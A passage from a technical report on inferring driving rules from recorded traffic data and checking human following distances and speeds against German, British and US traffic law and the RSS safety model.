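Liu and colleagues chose a speed limit of 40 m/s and a minimum distance of 20 m to make the test work. They rejected 30 and 35 m/s because the cars in many scenarios already start above those speeds. Distances of 40 and 60 m failed because the expert car kept driving off the road to maintain them. At 30 m/s, 20 m is a time gap of only 0.67 seconds. Because the limits were chosen this way, the benchmark measures how well software recovers a limit but doesn't show what limits German drivers follow.

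Real drivers would be harder to learn from, because they break their own rules. Liu and colleagues studied this by training simulated robots on demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trips broke the limit. The robots broke the limit more often when more of the demonstrated trips did. Most methods ruled out too many cells in small grid worlds, where the researchers could compare the learned limit with the true one cell by cell.

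Later researchers have reused the highD tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists them as its realistic driving tests, and *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports fewer violations and higher rewards on them than earlier methods. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) presents a method that learns collision-avoidance limits for a quadcopter and a swimming robot.

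*DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes software that learns a cost for each small movement from an inD recording of human traffic and forbids movements whose cost exceeds 0.05. The researchers tested it on inD, highD and the roundabout dataset rounD, and report that the planned trajectories never broke the learned limit. This result is close to guaranteed, because the planner enforces the same limit that the researchers use to count violations, and it doesn't show that the limit matches the one people follow. The researchers set the more familiar limits themselves instead of learning them from the data, fixing the top speed at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) and the minimum distance at 10 m.

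The published formula treats the term that makes the probabilities add up to one as a constant, although that term depends on the costs. If the formula is applied as written, the best fit would be a cost of zero for every movement, so no movement would be forbidden. The software presumably includes a step that the formula omits.

### Fitting a threshold in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. Lawyers and engineers can use it to write down statutes, but it can also express a rule with a number missing, which the recordings then supply. The rule "always keep headway above c" becomes

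$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(h(t)\ge c\big)$$

where G means "at every moment" and h(t) is the headway at time t. (Using "at least" instead of "above" makes no practical difference.) Many values of c make the statement true, including zero, so the team takes the largest one that every driver satisfies:

$$c^*=\min_i\,\min_t\,h_i(t)$$

The fitted threshold c is the shortest headway of any driver in the data. Suppose the shortest headways of ten drivers are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7 and 0.3 seconds. Then c is 0.3 seconds. Without the tenth driver it would be 0.9, so this one driver lowers the threshold for everyone by two thirds. The driver may be a tailgater, another car may have just cut in ahead, or the short headway may be a tracking error. The overlapping vehicles that Bogdoll and colleagues found in the Waymo data would even make c negative.

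Collecting more data weakens a rule that sets the minimum headway at the shortest one observed, until the rule permits almost any headway. If headways follow the lognormal curve from the NGSIM study, the shortest of 100 is typically about 0.5 seconds, and the shortest of 10,000 is about 0.3.

The usual remedy is to let a small share of the data break the rule. On the same curve, the threshold that 95% of headways satisfy is about 0.74 seconds for either sample size. The recordings don't determine the 95% figure, so someone has to decide how many drivers to count as exceptions.

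A team can also make the formula more precise, for instance by requiring drivers to restore a short headway within d seconds:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(h(t)<c\;\rightarrow\;\mathbf{F}_{[0,d]}\,h(t)\ge c\big)$$

F means "at some moment within this period". This version tolerates cut-ins, but it has two unknown numbers, the required gap c and the time d allowed to reach it, and different pairs of values can fit the same driver. If a driver's gap is 0.6 seconds just after a cut-in, 0.8 seconds two seconds later and 1.0 seconds after five, then c = 0.8 with d = 2 and c = 1.0 with d = 5 both fit her exactly. The team has to choose one number on other grounds before it can fit the other.

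### Readability, data and mixed driving styles

| Method | Readability | What it needs | Effect of mixed driving styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Good with a few weights, poor with 30 | Hundreds of examples or more, a list of features, possible alternative trajectories | One set of weights blends the styles |
| Constraint inference | Good if the limit involves two quantities that fit on a plot | Recorded trips, a simulator, a known reward | Drivers who break the limit distort it |
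| Threshold fitting | Best, because the rule is one sentence | A formula, accurate values for its quantities, many drivers | The most extreme driver sets the number, unless the team allows exceptions |

Threshold fitting is the easiest method to check, and a team can do it in a spreadsheet, but it is the least able to discover new rules because a person has to think of the rule first. Inverse reinforcement learning can reveal a trade-off that nobody had quantified, but only between features the researcher chose.

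Mixed driving styles are a problem for all three methods. In the lorry example, the 20% rate of pulling out could mean that a fifth of drivers always pull out, or that every driver does so one time in five. The fitted weights are the same in both cases and may not describe any real driver. Koev warns that a single reward fitted to calm and aggressive drivers tends to become an arbitrary average or favour one group. Researchers can fit separate rewards for several types of driver, but this takes more computation, and highD's tracks are too short to show a driver's type reliably.

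Koev proposes that designers choose how considerate the vehicle should be and add a term that pulls the learned reward towards that choice. The software still learns how to drive from the recordings, but the designer decides how much weight it gives to other people's progress. In tests on grid worlds and a simulated junction, this steered the software towards the chosen style. But all the demonstrations came from artificial drivers, so the tests don't show how it would perform in real mixed traffic. The approach also doesn't infer courtesy from data, though a regulator could at least inspect the designer's setting.

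### One dataset, three explanations

Even perfectly uniform behaviour can have several explanations. For example, a recording might show twenty vans on a clear road, all travelling at 25 m/s, when the only other speed available was 27 m/s.

| Explanation | Chance that all twenty travel at 25 m/s | What an autonomous vehicle should do |
|---|---|---|
| Strong preference (27 m/s costs 6 units more) | 95% | Drive at 25 m/s unless going faster is worth the cost |
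| Hard limit that drivers accept | 100% | Never exceed 25 m/s |
| Engines that cannot go faster | 100% | Ignore the vans when choosing its speed |

The 95% comes from the maximum-entropy formula, which gives each van a 0.25% chance of choosing 27 m/s. The difference between 95% and 100% is far too small to tell the three explanations apart, yet each leads to a different vehicle.

The team needs recordings of situations in which going faster is worth more, such as a van overtaking and holding up a queue, because more recordings of vans on clear roads would hardly help. If such a situation reduces the extra cost from 6 units to 1, about 27% of the vans should speed up under the first explanation and none under the second. A downhill stretch would test the third explanation, because a van held back only by its engine can gain speed there.

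Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that it is impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether someone is obeying a limit or pursuing a reward, so they assume that the reward is known. Any mistake in the assumed reward can then distort the inferred limit. If the assumed reward counts time but not fuel, and the van drivers are driving slowly to save fuel, the software will infer a speed limit that no driver has in mind.

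### Plain imitation

Developers can also copy people's actions without first inferring an explicit rule. In behaviour cloning, a neural network learns to reproduce the acceleration and steering that people chose in each recorded situation. Developers don't have to supply a list of features, a reward or a formula, but the learned rule isn't in a form people can read, so nobody can compare it with a statute.

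Yildirim and Fallah (2023), in *Human-Like Autonomous Driving on Dense Traffic*, trained several imitators on 15 highD recordings and tested them on 15 others.

| Driver | Average speed | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 104.3 km/h | – |
| Behaviour cloning | 103.0 km/h | 11.4 |
| Behaviour cloning with a mixture of outcomes | 104.0 km/h | 10.6 |
| Adversarial imitation | 122.9 km/h | 34.7 |
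| Adversarial imitation with a collision penalty | 90.8 km/h | 30.4 |

One version of behaviour cloning predicts several possible actions with a probability for each, which helps when drivers handle the same situation differently. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that predicts the average action steers straight at it. Adversarial imitation trains one network to drive and another to distinguish its driving from a human's. The first is trained to produce driving that the second classifies as human.

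The mixture version matched the human average speed to within 0.4 km/h but still crashed. Small errors take an imitator into situations that no recorded driver was in, where it has nothing to copy, so the errors grow. The recordings also contain no collisions, so it can't learn from them what to avoid. However, the collision counts overstate the danger because the other cars replay their recorded paths and can't react to the added car, which made some of the crashes unavoidable. The counts are useful mainly for comparing the imitators.

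As a side effect of the collision penalty, the adversarial imitator learned to coast while the road around it was empty, which delayed its encounters with traffic. The penalty was a small hand-written rule, and the software learned to satisfy it without driving much better.

### Road rules that emerged without human driving data

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, trained simulated cars without recordings of human driving. The cars drove on artificial roads and on real road layouts, and earned reward for reaching a destination quickly and smoothly. They lost reward for crashing or leaving the road, and in a crash both cars lost the same amount, whoever was at fault. Each car sensed its surroundings with a simulated lidar with a range of 50 m. To make perception worse, the researchers deleted a random share of the lidar's beams.

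Seven habits emerged:

| Habit | What the cars did | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying traffic lights | Crossed on red less often | More cars and noisier lidar; a lone car had no need to obey |
| Keeping to lanes | Drove on the right | Many cars; 25% or 50% of beams missing helped, 75% spoiled the training |
| Right of way | Left the junction in order of arrival 85% of the time | Junction with a real layout |
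| Signalling | Sent the car behind a message that matched their heading | Stronger with noisier lidar |
| Fast lanes | Faster cars kept right, slower ones left | One-way road, cars of differing performance |
| Safe distance | Kept it 98.5% of the time | Junctions with real layouts |
| Care near pedestrians | Mostly stayed more than 6 m away | Crosswalk with up to ten pedestrians |

With few cars on the road, lanes did not emerge, and the cars moved around the junction as if it were a roundabout. With good perception, the cars could often cross safely on red. They relied on lights and lanes mainly when their perception was poor. This supports the idea that such rules exist because they solve a problem, and that drivers can arrive at them without copying anyone.

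Pal and colleagues define the safe distance as the square of the closing speed divided by twice the maximum braking. People in the nuScenes dataset kept this distance 99.6% of the time. But like time to collision, this measure misses steady tailgating, because the required distance is zero when both cars travel at the same speed. Neither figure indicates what headway people prefer.

The designers also supplied much of what made coordination possible, including the roads, the traffic lights and the reward. All the cars shared one neural network, and training maximised their combined reward. If that network learns to drive on the right, every car does so at once. Human drivers can't coordinate this way, because each has to guess what the others will do.

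Simulation can show that a convention is useful, but not which one people follow. The simulated fast cars kept right, whereas drivers on German motorways overtake on the left. Pal and colleagues had to watch the trained cars to find out which of the three signal values the cars treated as red. A vehicle that joins traffic has to follow the local convention, even if another would work equally well. A developer can look up in the law which side to drive on, but needs recordings to find out how closely people follow the car ahead.

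## Comparing human driving with traffic law

A team that has learned a following distance from recordings still has to check whether that distance is legal. This is harder than checking a speed limit because the statutes describe the required distance in words. California's entire rule, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, is that drivers may not follow "more closely than is reasonable and prudent", with due regard for speed, traffic and the condition of the road. Researchers have to convert such wording into a distance in metres before they can count violations.

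### From legal wording to metres

Germany's § 4(1) generally requires drivers to leave enough room to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, and it forbids the driver ahead from braking hard without a compelling reason. Britain's Highway Code has almost the same duty to leave room in *Rule 126*, but it sets two different numerical standards. Under this rule, drivers should never get closer than the overall stopping distance, and they should leave at least a two-second gap on high-speed roads. The overall stopping distance is 53 m (2.4 seconds) at 50 mph and 96 m (3.1 seconds) at 70 mph, according to UKROEd's *Campaign urges drivers to use the two-second rule*. That distance is enough even if the car ahead stops dead, for example by hitting something, while a two-second gap is enough only if that car also needs some distance to stop.

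Both sentences use "should", so a gap of 1.9 seconds is not in itself an offence. Police can still treat tailgating as careless or dangerous driving, and National Highways' *Tailgating and how to avoid it* warns that it can lead to fines.

German courts have supplied numbers that the statute lacks. Haufe's *Sicherheitsabstand*, a legal commentary, lists the main ones. The usual standard is half the speedometer reading, so a driver at 100 km/h should leave 50 m. On fast roads the gap must in any case be at least the distance covered in 1.5 seconds, and a gap of less than 0.8 seconds counts as endangering others. Half the speedometer reading is always 1.8 seconds, whatever the speed:

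$$\frac{v_{\text{km/h}}/2}{v_{\text{km/h}}/3.6}=1.8\text{ s}$$

Substantial fines begin at half that distance. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Bußgeldkatalog-Verordnung* (2013), Germany's national schedule of fines, last amended in August 2026, sets a fine of €75 or more for driving faster than 80 km/h with a gap in metres of less than a quarter of the speedometer reading. A driver who leaves more than that but still too little pays only a €35 warning charge. The schedule does not define "too little", so the courts have to decide how large a gap can still draw the €35 charge.

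| Standard | Gap at 100 km/h | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| American three-second advice | 83.3 m | 3.0 |
| British two-second rule | 55.6 m | 2.0 |
| Half the speedometer, German practice | 50 m | 1.8 |
| German courts' minimum on fast roads | 41.7 m | 1.5 |
| German fines of €75 or more | below 25 m | below 0.9 |
| "Endangering" gap, German courts | below 22.2 m | below 0.8 |

All of these apply to dry roads. Rule 126 calls for at least double the gap on wet roads, a minimum of 111 m at 100 km/h, and up to ten times the gap on icy roads.

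The distances in the table are measured from bumper to bumper. Time headway also includes the length of the car ahead, and a 5 m car adds 0.18 seconds at 100 km/h. A team that compares a headway column with a legal gap without checking the definition will therefore miss some violations.

Many drivers follow more closely than official advice recommends, but not closely enough to incur the larger fines. In Britain, a quarter of drivers in free-flowing traffic leave a gap of less than two seconds, according to Department for Transport figures in GB News' *Drivers warned of little-known Highway Code rule 'enforced by police'*. In highD's inner lane, Li and Yang found a mean headway of 1.19 seconds, which breaks the half-speedometer rule but would draw a fine of at most €35. A quarter of the headways there were 0.75 seconds or less, short enough for the larger fines if sustained at speeds above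 80 km/h.

### A formula and a temporal-logic statement

The German duty can also be worked out from physics. If the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, it stops after v²/2a metres. The follower first travels on at full speed during her reaction time and then brakes too. She stays behind if the gap is at least the difference between the two distances. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes decision-making software for automated vehicles, uses this formula for § 4:

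$$d_{\text{safe}}=v\,t_d+\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2a_{\text{lead}}}$$

Here v and a are the follower's speed and maximum braking, and t_d is the follower's reaction time. At 100 km/h, with a reaction time of 1 second and equal brakes, the braking distances cancel and the safe gap is 27.8 m. If the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower only at 6 m/s², the safe gap is 43.9 m. If the car ahead stops instantly, the last term disappears and the same follower needs 92 m. The statute does not specify which of these cases a driver must allow for.

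The result therefore depends heavily on the chosen braking values. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) sets one of them so that its safe distance, taken from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, roughly matches the half-speedometer rule. The match is therefore not independent support for that German practice. The simple formula above also compares only where the two cars stop. If the follower has better brakes, she could hit the car ahead while both are still moving, so a careful checker has to test the whole braking manoeuvre.

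With the formula in place, the duty becomes a statement in temporal logic. For driver i and any vehicle j:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{precedes}(j,i)\;\rightarrow\;\text{gap}_{ij}>d_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

At every moment, if vehicle j is directly ahead of vehicle i, the gap between them must exceed the safe distance. The "if" clause is the premise. It defines when the rule applies, so exceptions belong there.

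The words "as a rule" in § 4 leave room for one important exception. German courts do not blame a driver whose gap shrinks briefly because the car ahead braked suddenly or changed lane. Haufe cites a ruling from Hamm that requires the gap to be too short for at least 3 seconds or 140 m. Other courts ask for 150 to 200 m, and those in Koblenz and Oldenburg accept even a brief shortfall. A team that follows the Hamm ruling could add a condition to the premise that switches the rule off for three seconds after a cut-in:

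$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{precedes}(j,i)\wedge\neg\,\text{recent cut-in}(j,i)\;\rightarrow\;\text{gap}_{ij}>d_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

Case law thus suggests a value for the time allowed to restore a short headway, which threshold fitting could not determine from recordings alone.

German police collect similar evidence by filming approaching traffic from a bridge. They calculate the gap between vehicles from their speed and the time between them on a marked 50 m stretch. They also film a longer stretch before it to show that the gap was too short for more than a moment. A drone recording can support the same check if each vehicle stays in view long enough. A vehicle travelling at 100 km/h covers 140 m in 5 seconds.

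### Unsafe distances at German and Chinese merges

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates a set of German rules for dual carriageways into temporal logic and counts how often people broke them. It splits each rule into a premise and a conclusion, adds the exceptions to the premise, and divides both parts into conditions that software can test.

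Much of the work was finding numbers for vague words. Under § 5(2), drivers may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed. A court had set this difference at 10 km/h for lorries, and Esterle and colleagues used the same value for cars. The Hessisches Ministerium für Wirtschaft's *Bußgeldkatalog* (2025), a guide to German fines, supports that choice because it applies the rule to all motor vehicles. Esterle and colleagues had no legal source for other numbers, such as their definition of dense traffic as at least eight vehicles within 20 m.

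They then replayed two merging scenes from the INTERACTION dataset, one German and one Chinese, and checked every vehicle at every time step.

| Rule | German scene | Chinese scene | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance to the vehicle ahead | About 8% | About 4% | Time |
| Safe distance to the vehicle behind when changing lane | About 25% | About 25% | Lane changes |
| Zipper merge | About 1% | More than 2% | Vehicles |

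Chinese drivers also broke the rule on overtaking speed much more often. Their violation rates measure compliance with German rules, so they don't show how often those drivers broke the law that applied to them.

The 8% probably includes some lawful driving. The distance rule applied at all times, with no exception for cut-ins, and the recordings show merges, where vehicles repeatedly move in and shorten the gap. A driver who then drops back promptly has done nothing wrong under the Hamm ruling, but the software counts her as violating the rule until the gap is long enough.

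The lane-change figure also needs careful interpretation. The regulations forbid endangering traffic from behind when pulling out to overtake. Esterle and colleagues extended this rule to every lane change and counted any gap shorter than the safe distance as a violation. By this measure, many ordinary merges in dense traffic are violations. At the crowded Chinese on-ramp from the earlier courtesy study, merges ended with about 5 to 7 m between cars. If both cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, and the driver behind has a reaction time of 1 second, a 7 m gap is too short at any speed above 25 km/h, even if that driver has slowed down to let the other car in.

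The zipper-merge rate appears to be a share of all vehicles, including those with nobody to let in, so the rate may be higher when there was someone to let in. Esterle and colleagues point out that the regulations do not explain how the zipper rule relates to the priority of through traffic. But according to the Hessian guide, the rule does not apply at motorway on-ramps, where joining drivers have to wait if necessary. If the software applied the rule beside an acceleration lane, it would flag through drivers for using their priority.

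### How reaction time changes the count

Esterle and colleagues found many more unsafe distances than an earlier study that used a similar formula. They attribute the difference to reaction time, which they set at 1 second and the earlier study left out.

When two cars have equal speeds and brakes, the formula reduces to v·t_d, so reaction time is the only thing that determines the required gap. With a reaction time of zero, a driver 1 m behind the next car at 100 km/h complies. The headway curve from the NGSIM study can illustrate what happens as the assumed time increases. If we treat its headways as gaps in seconds, the share of violations is:

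| Assumed reaction time | Required gap at 100 km/h | Share in violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0% |
| 0.5 s | 13.9 m | 0.5% |
| 1.0 s | 27.8 m | 17% |
| 1.5 s | 41.7 m | 48% |
| 2.0 s | 55.6 m | 73% |

The driving is the same in every row; only the assumed reaction time changes. Typical gaps are between 1 and 2 seconds, so a small change in that assumption changes whether many drivers count as following unsafely. A rate of unsafe following therefore means little without the assumed reaction time, and a team should report the rate for several values.

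### Conformity scores in the Waymo data

Bogdoll and colleagues measured how far drivers deviate from a rule as well as how often. Their rule conformity is a score between 0 and 1 for how fully behaviour satisfies a formalised rule. They interpreted § 4 through the American three-second rule, since the Waymo recordings come from the United States:

$$RC_{\text{distance}}=\min\left(1,\frac{\text{gap}}{3v}\right),\qquad RC_{\text{speed}}=\min\left(1,\frac{\text{limit}}{v}\right)$$

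A driver at 3 m/s should leave 9 m to the vehicle ahead. If she leaves 8.5 m, she scores 0.94. A driver with no vehicle ahead within three seconds scores 1.

The distance analysis covers 14,317,443 data points, each the average score of one driver in one short scenario. The overall score is 0.867. More than half the drivers complied fully, almost 80% scored at least 0.75, and hardly any scored below 0.4. The speed limit analysis covers 4,400,350 data points and gives a score of 0.967, with full compliance more than 60% of the time.

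An average score of 0.867 would result if every driver followed at 2.6 seconds, but also if four fifths left three seconds or more and one fifth followed at 1 second. The second case is much more dangerous. The score also does not mean that 87% of drivers obeyed the rule. Bogdoll and colleagues therefore publish the full distribution, which is more useful than the average.

The three-second rule is also strict by German standards. A driver who keeps a gap in metres of exactly half their speed in km/h would score 0.6, and one at the threshold for a €75 fine would score 0.3. Scores below 0.4, which are rare in the Waymo data, mean average gaps under 1.2 seconds, and many drivers in highD's inner lane would score this low. The difference between the datasets may come from the roads as much as the drivers, because Waymo recorded mostly in cities and suburbs.

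A speed score of 0.75 means driving 33% above the limit, or 67 km/h where the limit is 50, because the score is the limit divided by the speed. Bogdoll and colleagues slightly understate this as 25%.

The two scores also cover different drivers. The researchers removed vehicles slower than 5 km/h from the distance score and vehicles slower than 80% of the limit from the speed score. The speed filter lowers the average because it excludes many drivers who would have scored 1. Drivers still obeyed the speed limit better than the distance rule, which makes the gap between the two scores a little more convincing. The distance score may also contain errors, because the software projects each car straight ahead and ignores lanes. On a bend, the projected path can hit a car in the next lane or miss the one the driver is following.

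### Speeding, cyclists and solid lines in four datasets

Kurenkov and colleagues applied the same tests to Lyft, nuPlan, DeepUrban and Argoverse 2, a dataset that cars recorded in six cities. They based several tests on German law. The table gives the share of road users that each test flagged, using the training part of the first three datasets.

| Test | Lyft | nuPlan | Argoverse 2 | DeepUrban |
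|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed above 14 m/s | 4.48% | 1.32% | 6.32% | 3.01% |
| Time to collision below 2 s | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.42% | 0.00% |
| Less than 1.5 m to the side of a cyclist | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Crossing a solid line | 0.16% | 0.88% | 0.78% | 0.04% |

The speed test uses about 50 km/h as the limit on every road. It flags a driver who lawfully exceeds that speed on a road with a 70 km/h limit and misses one who drives at 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. Argoverse 2 may therefore have more speeding than nuPlan, or just more roads with higher limits.

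The flagged shares for cyclists are tiny at least partly because they include all road users, most of whom never come near a cyclist. But in every dataset except Lyft, more than a quarter of the sideways distances between vehicles and nearby cyclists were under 1.5 m. A shorter distance is not necessarily a violation, because the 1.5 m minimum applies when a driver overtakes in a built-up area. The German regulations also suspend it at junctions for cyclists who have ridden up beside waiting cars.

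In nuPlan's validation data, 1.76% of road users crossed a solid line, twice the share in its training data. A twofold difference between two datasets would therefore be weak evidence that drivers in one city are more careful than drivers in another.

Kurenkov and colleagues measured gaps between vehicles but set no minimum, because a short gap to a stationary vehicle can be safe. Their study therefore has no violation rate for following distance to compare with the other two.

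### Why the rates cannot be pooled

A driver travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a road with a 60 km/h limit, 20 m behind a car at the same speed, gets different results from different tests. Esterle and colleagues' test requires a gap of 15 m, assuming a 1-second reaction time and equal brakes, so she passes. The three-second rule requires 45 m, so she scores 0.44, and she also breaks the half-speedometer rule, which requires 27 m. Kurenkov and colleagues' test does not measure her gap but flags her speed, which is legal. An average of these results would not meaningfully describe her driving.

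The denominators of violation rates also differ. Esterle and colleagues divide some violations by time and others by the number of vehicles. They show that unsafe lane changes almost disappear as a share of total driving time, because each one counts for only an instant. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes the same effect in a compliance score that divides by all time steps. If a rule applies in 2% of the steps and a driver breaks it in half of those, the driver scores 99 out of 100. Dividing by only the steps where the rule applies gives 50. The first score is adequate for comparing two vehicles in identical scenes, which is how the paper uses it, but it does not measure how well a driver obeys the rule.

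*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) used software to check 20 automated vehicles against requirements from traffic law. It uses yet another denominator, reporting the share of vehicles that committed each violation. The tests took place on real roads with virtual traffic, in 15 situations that the researchers designed to provoke violations, so the rates are bound to be higher than in ordinary traffic.

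Perception errors, such as overlapping vehicles in the Waymo data and wrong headings in the Lyft data, add false violations at different rates. Pooling the datasets would not cancel these errors, because they all increase the violation count.

Compliance with traffic law also varies with road and weather conditions. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026), software that had learned from expert driving obeyed a safe-speed rule in 98% to 100% of cases in most conditions, but in only 43.6% on icy roads. The paper attributes the low rate to the demonstrations, which did not always comply with the rules. In a dataset with little driving on ice, a high average would hide this problem.

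A team can still compare countries or datasets if it applies the same formula, reaction time, filters and denominator to the original tracks. It should then compare similar roads at similar speeds.

### Sorting the mismatches

A violation count becomes useful once the team knows what kind of mismatch it is looking at. The following checks sort them, and their order matters:

1. **Measurement error.** Recalculate the violation with positions and speeds shifted by the dataset's known error, and watch the video if there is one. If the violation disappears, the data can't support it. Some vehicles in the Lyft data, for example, seem to cross a solid line by more than 3 m, probably because the software recorded their heading or size wrongly. *SinD 2.0* avoids another error of this kind by removing parked and long-stationary objects before it counts violations.
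2. **Lawful exception.** Check whether the rule applied at that place and moment. Suppose a car moves in 15 m ahead of a driver at 100 km/h, and she has restored a gap of 50 m three seconds later. She was too close for a moment, but the Hamm ruling would not hold her responsible.
3. **Dangerous breach.** Calculate what would happen if the other road user did something foreseeable, such as braking hard. Suppose a driver follows 12 m behind another car at 100 km/h for ten seconds. The car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², and she brakes equally hard one second later. She hits it 2.5 seconds after it began to brake, going 22 km/h faster.
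4. **Tolerated breach.** Look for evidence that other people and the authorities accept what remains. A driver who stays 35 m behind the next car at 100 km/h on a dry road breaks the half-speedometer rule. She would pay at most €35, and the average driver in highD's inner lane follows about as closely. With equal brakes and a reaction time of 1 second, she could also stop in time.

The danger check comes before the tolerance check because a common habit can still be dangerous. If a breach passes the danger check but there is no evidence that people accept it, the team should record it as unresolved. Whether a vehicle may copy a tolerated breach is a separate decision.

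The line between the last two categories depends on the assumed braking and reaction times. If the driver with the 35 m gap can brake at only 6 m/s² and the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s², she needs a gap of 43.9 m, and her breach becomes dangerous. The team should therefore repeat the third check with the worst brakes and slowest reactions that it considers realistic.

The schedule of fines is public and numerical, but it makes a poor boundary for safe driving because a low fine is poor evidence of safety. With equal brakes and a 1-second reaction time, the formula requires 27.8 m at 100 km/h, so a driver at 26 m fails it but is fined only €35. Some of the other legal thresholds depend on intent, which affects guilt but not braking distance. Intent doubles the fine, but in *Annahme von Vorsatz bei Unterschreitung des erforderlichen Abstandes* (2019), Bavaria's highest state court (BayObLG)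 held that judges can normally presume it only at two tenths of the half-speedometer distance, or 10 m at 100 km/h. The Hessian guide's examples of criminal coercion include staying 5 m behind a car at 120 km/h while sounding the horn or flashing the headlights, but trajectory data record only the gap and speed, not the horn or headlights.

A reviewer can correct a violation rate by checking a random sample, since millions of violations are too many to sort by hand. Suppose software flags 8% of driving time, and a reviewer examines 200 flagged moments from different vehicles. If 90 turn out to be measurement errors or lawful exceptions, 55% are real violations, and the corrected rate is 4.4% of driving time. The margin of error on the 55% is about 7 percentage points, which puts the corrected rate between 3.8% and 5.0%. The reviewer should also examine some unflagged moments, because the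 software may have missed violations. Esterle and colleagues named both kinds of error as the next thing to check in their results.

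## Comparing human driving with safety standards

A legal following distance may still be too short to prevent a crash, so engineers have developed standards based on physics. The best known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed it. RSS turns the legal duty of care into formulas built on five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where the view is blocked, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

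In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020), an engineer at Intel, which then owned Mobileye, describes RSS as a formal model of implicit driving rules. He writes that these rules vary with culture, and that what counts as a safe distance may differ between Germany and Italy. RSS accounts for those differences through its parameters.

### Deriving the RSS distance

The RSS distance resembles the stopping-distance formula for § 4 of the German regulations, but it also allows for a follower who is still accelerating when the car ahead brakes. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, derives it by assuming the worst behaviour of both cars:

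1. **Reaction.** The follower, at speed v_r, takes ρ seconds to start braking. At constant speed she would cover v_r·ρ in that time.
2. **Acceleration.** In the worst case she is speeding up at a_max while she reacts. This adds ½a_max·ρ² to the distance and raises her speed to u = v_r + a_max·ρ.
3. **Follower's braking.** She then brakes at b_min or harder. The distance she needs is at most u²/2b_min.
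4. **Leader's braking.** The car ahead, at speed v_f, brakes at up to b_max and still travels at least v_f²/2b_max before it stops. This distance counts in the follower's favour.

Together these give

$$d_{\text{RSS}}=v_r\rho+\frac{a_{\max}\rho^2}{2}+\frac{u^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

The next table shows this calculation for two cars at 100 km/h, with an acceleration of 5 m/s², the follower braking at 6 m/s² and the leader braking at 8 m/s².

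| Part of the distance | Reaction time 0.6 s | Reaction time 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 16.7 m | 27.8 m |
| Acceleration | 0.9 m | 2.5 m |
| Follower's braking | 78.9 m | 89.5 m |
| Leader's braking | −48.2 m | −48.2 m |
| Required gap | 48.3 m | 71.6 m |

*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* roughly matched the values in the 0.6-second column to Germany's half-speedometer rule (50 m at this speed). The extra 0.4 seconds of reaction time adds 23 m, although a car at constant speed covers only 11 m in that time. Most of the rest comes from assuming that the follower is still accelerating and so has to brake from a higher speed.

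Hasuo proves that a driver who starts with this gap and responds as described cannot hit the car ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also proves that no collisions occur, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Both guarantees apply as long as their assumptions hold.

One of those assumptions is that the leader can brake harder than the follower. The gap is then smallest either at the start or when the follower has stopped, so the formula only has to cover those two moments. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Koopman, Osyk and Weast give an example where the assumption fails. A lorry that can brake at 5 m/s² is ahead of a car that can brake at 8 m/s². Both are travelling at 100 km/h, and the car's driver reacts after 1 second without accelerating. The original formula requires no gap, because the car needs less road to stop. But the car would hit the lorry while both were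 still moving unless it started at least 6.7 m behind.

Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for such cases and use whichever distance is longer. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates critical situations for testing automated vehicles, also takes the larger of two lower bounds.

### How the parameters decide who is unsafe

Published parameter values differ widely. The next table applies several sets of these values to two cars at 100 km/h. The last column shows how many drivers would be too close if their gaps followed the headway curve from the NGSIM study.

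| Parameter values | Reaction | Acceleration | Follower / leader braking | Required gap | Too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the half-speedometer rule | 0.6 s | 5 m/s² | 6 / 8 m/s² | 48 m | 62% |
| Hasuo's example | 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 4 / 8 m/s² | 61 m | 80% |
| Half-speedometer values, slower reaction | 1.0 s | 5 m/s² | 6 / 8 m/s² | 72 m | 89% |
| Intel, automated car | 1.0 s | 3.5 m/s² | 4 / 8 m/s² | 104 m | 98% |
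| Intel, other drivers | 2.0 s | 3.5 m/s² | 4 / 8 m/s² | 166 m | Over 99% |

The percentages are only illustrative, because the NGSIM curve comes from congested traffic. But even 48 m is a gap of 1.7 seconds, and three quarters of the headways in highD's inner lane were 1.5 seconds or less. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* found 99,656 pairs of cars in highD that broke the RSS distance at least momentarily.

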